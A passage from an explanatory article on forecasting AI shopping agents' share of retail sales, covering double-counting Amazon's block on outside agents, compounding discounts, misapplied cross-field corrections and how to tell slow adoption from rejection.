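Retailers' accounts would provide better evidence. The State of AI Report tracks earnings calls for the first firm figures on purchases by agents. In November, Target's chief executive told analysts only that agentic shopping accounted for a small amount of sales, according to Wahba. The first retailers to publish agents' share of sales will probably be those where it is high, so the first figures are likely to overstate the trend.

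### How the adjustment goes wrong

A forecaster can easily discount twice for the same cause. The count of one order in 6,150 already reflects Amazon's block, because shoppers could not send outside agents there. A forecaster who projects from that count to 4% and then subtracts 40% for Amazon has counted the block twice. A further cut makes sense only if the projection assumed that Amazon would admit outside agents, or if more shops block them. Similarly, the 7% figure for customers who use company chatbots already reflects distrust, weak software and lack of availability.

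Small discounts also compound quickly. Taking 20% off a forecast for each of the five bottlenecks leaves only 33% of it (0.8⁵). If one bottleneck is much tighter than the others, loosening or tightening the rest may change nothing, and a single discount for that bottleneck is enough.

Another mistake is to apply the same discount to every field. Bot-era forecasts of automated customer service were about ten times too high. Dividing the 68% projection for large organisations in 2028 by ten would give 7%, but 40% are already scaling agents. Even within a field, a discount that suits a forecast of use can be far too large for a forecast of availability.

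Finally, slow adoption can be mistaken for rejection. Suppose agents' share of online spending multiplies by 3.5 each year, instead of the 4.5 needed to reach the forecast 15% by the end of 2030. The share will then be 5.4%, about a third of the forecast, and critics will call the forecast a failure. At the same pace, though, it would pass 15% only ten months later. If the share multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would be 1.4% at the end of 2030 and would take another two and a half years to reach 15%. Forrester noted that OpenAI's own statement on withdrawing Instant Checkout included the word "temporary".

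A forecaster can tell delayed adoption from refusal by checking whether use is growing among people who already have access. Agent purchases are still rare but multiplying, so it makes sense to forecast a later date and leave the eventual level of adoption open. Use of company chatbots has not grown since 2022, even though many customers could have used one, so the forecast for their eventual use should be lower unless companies begin to send every customer contact to an agent first.
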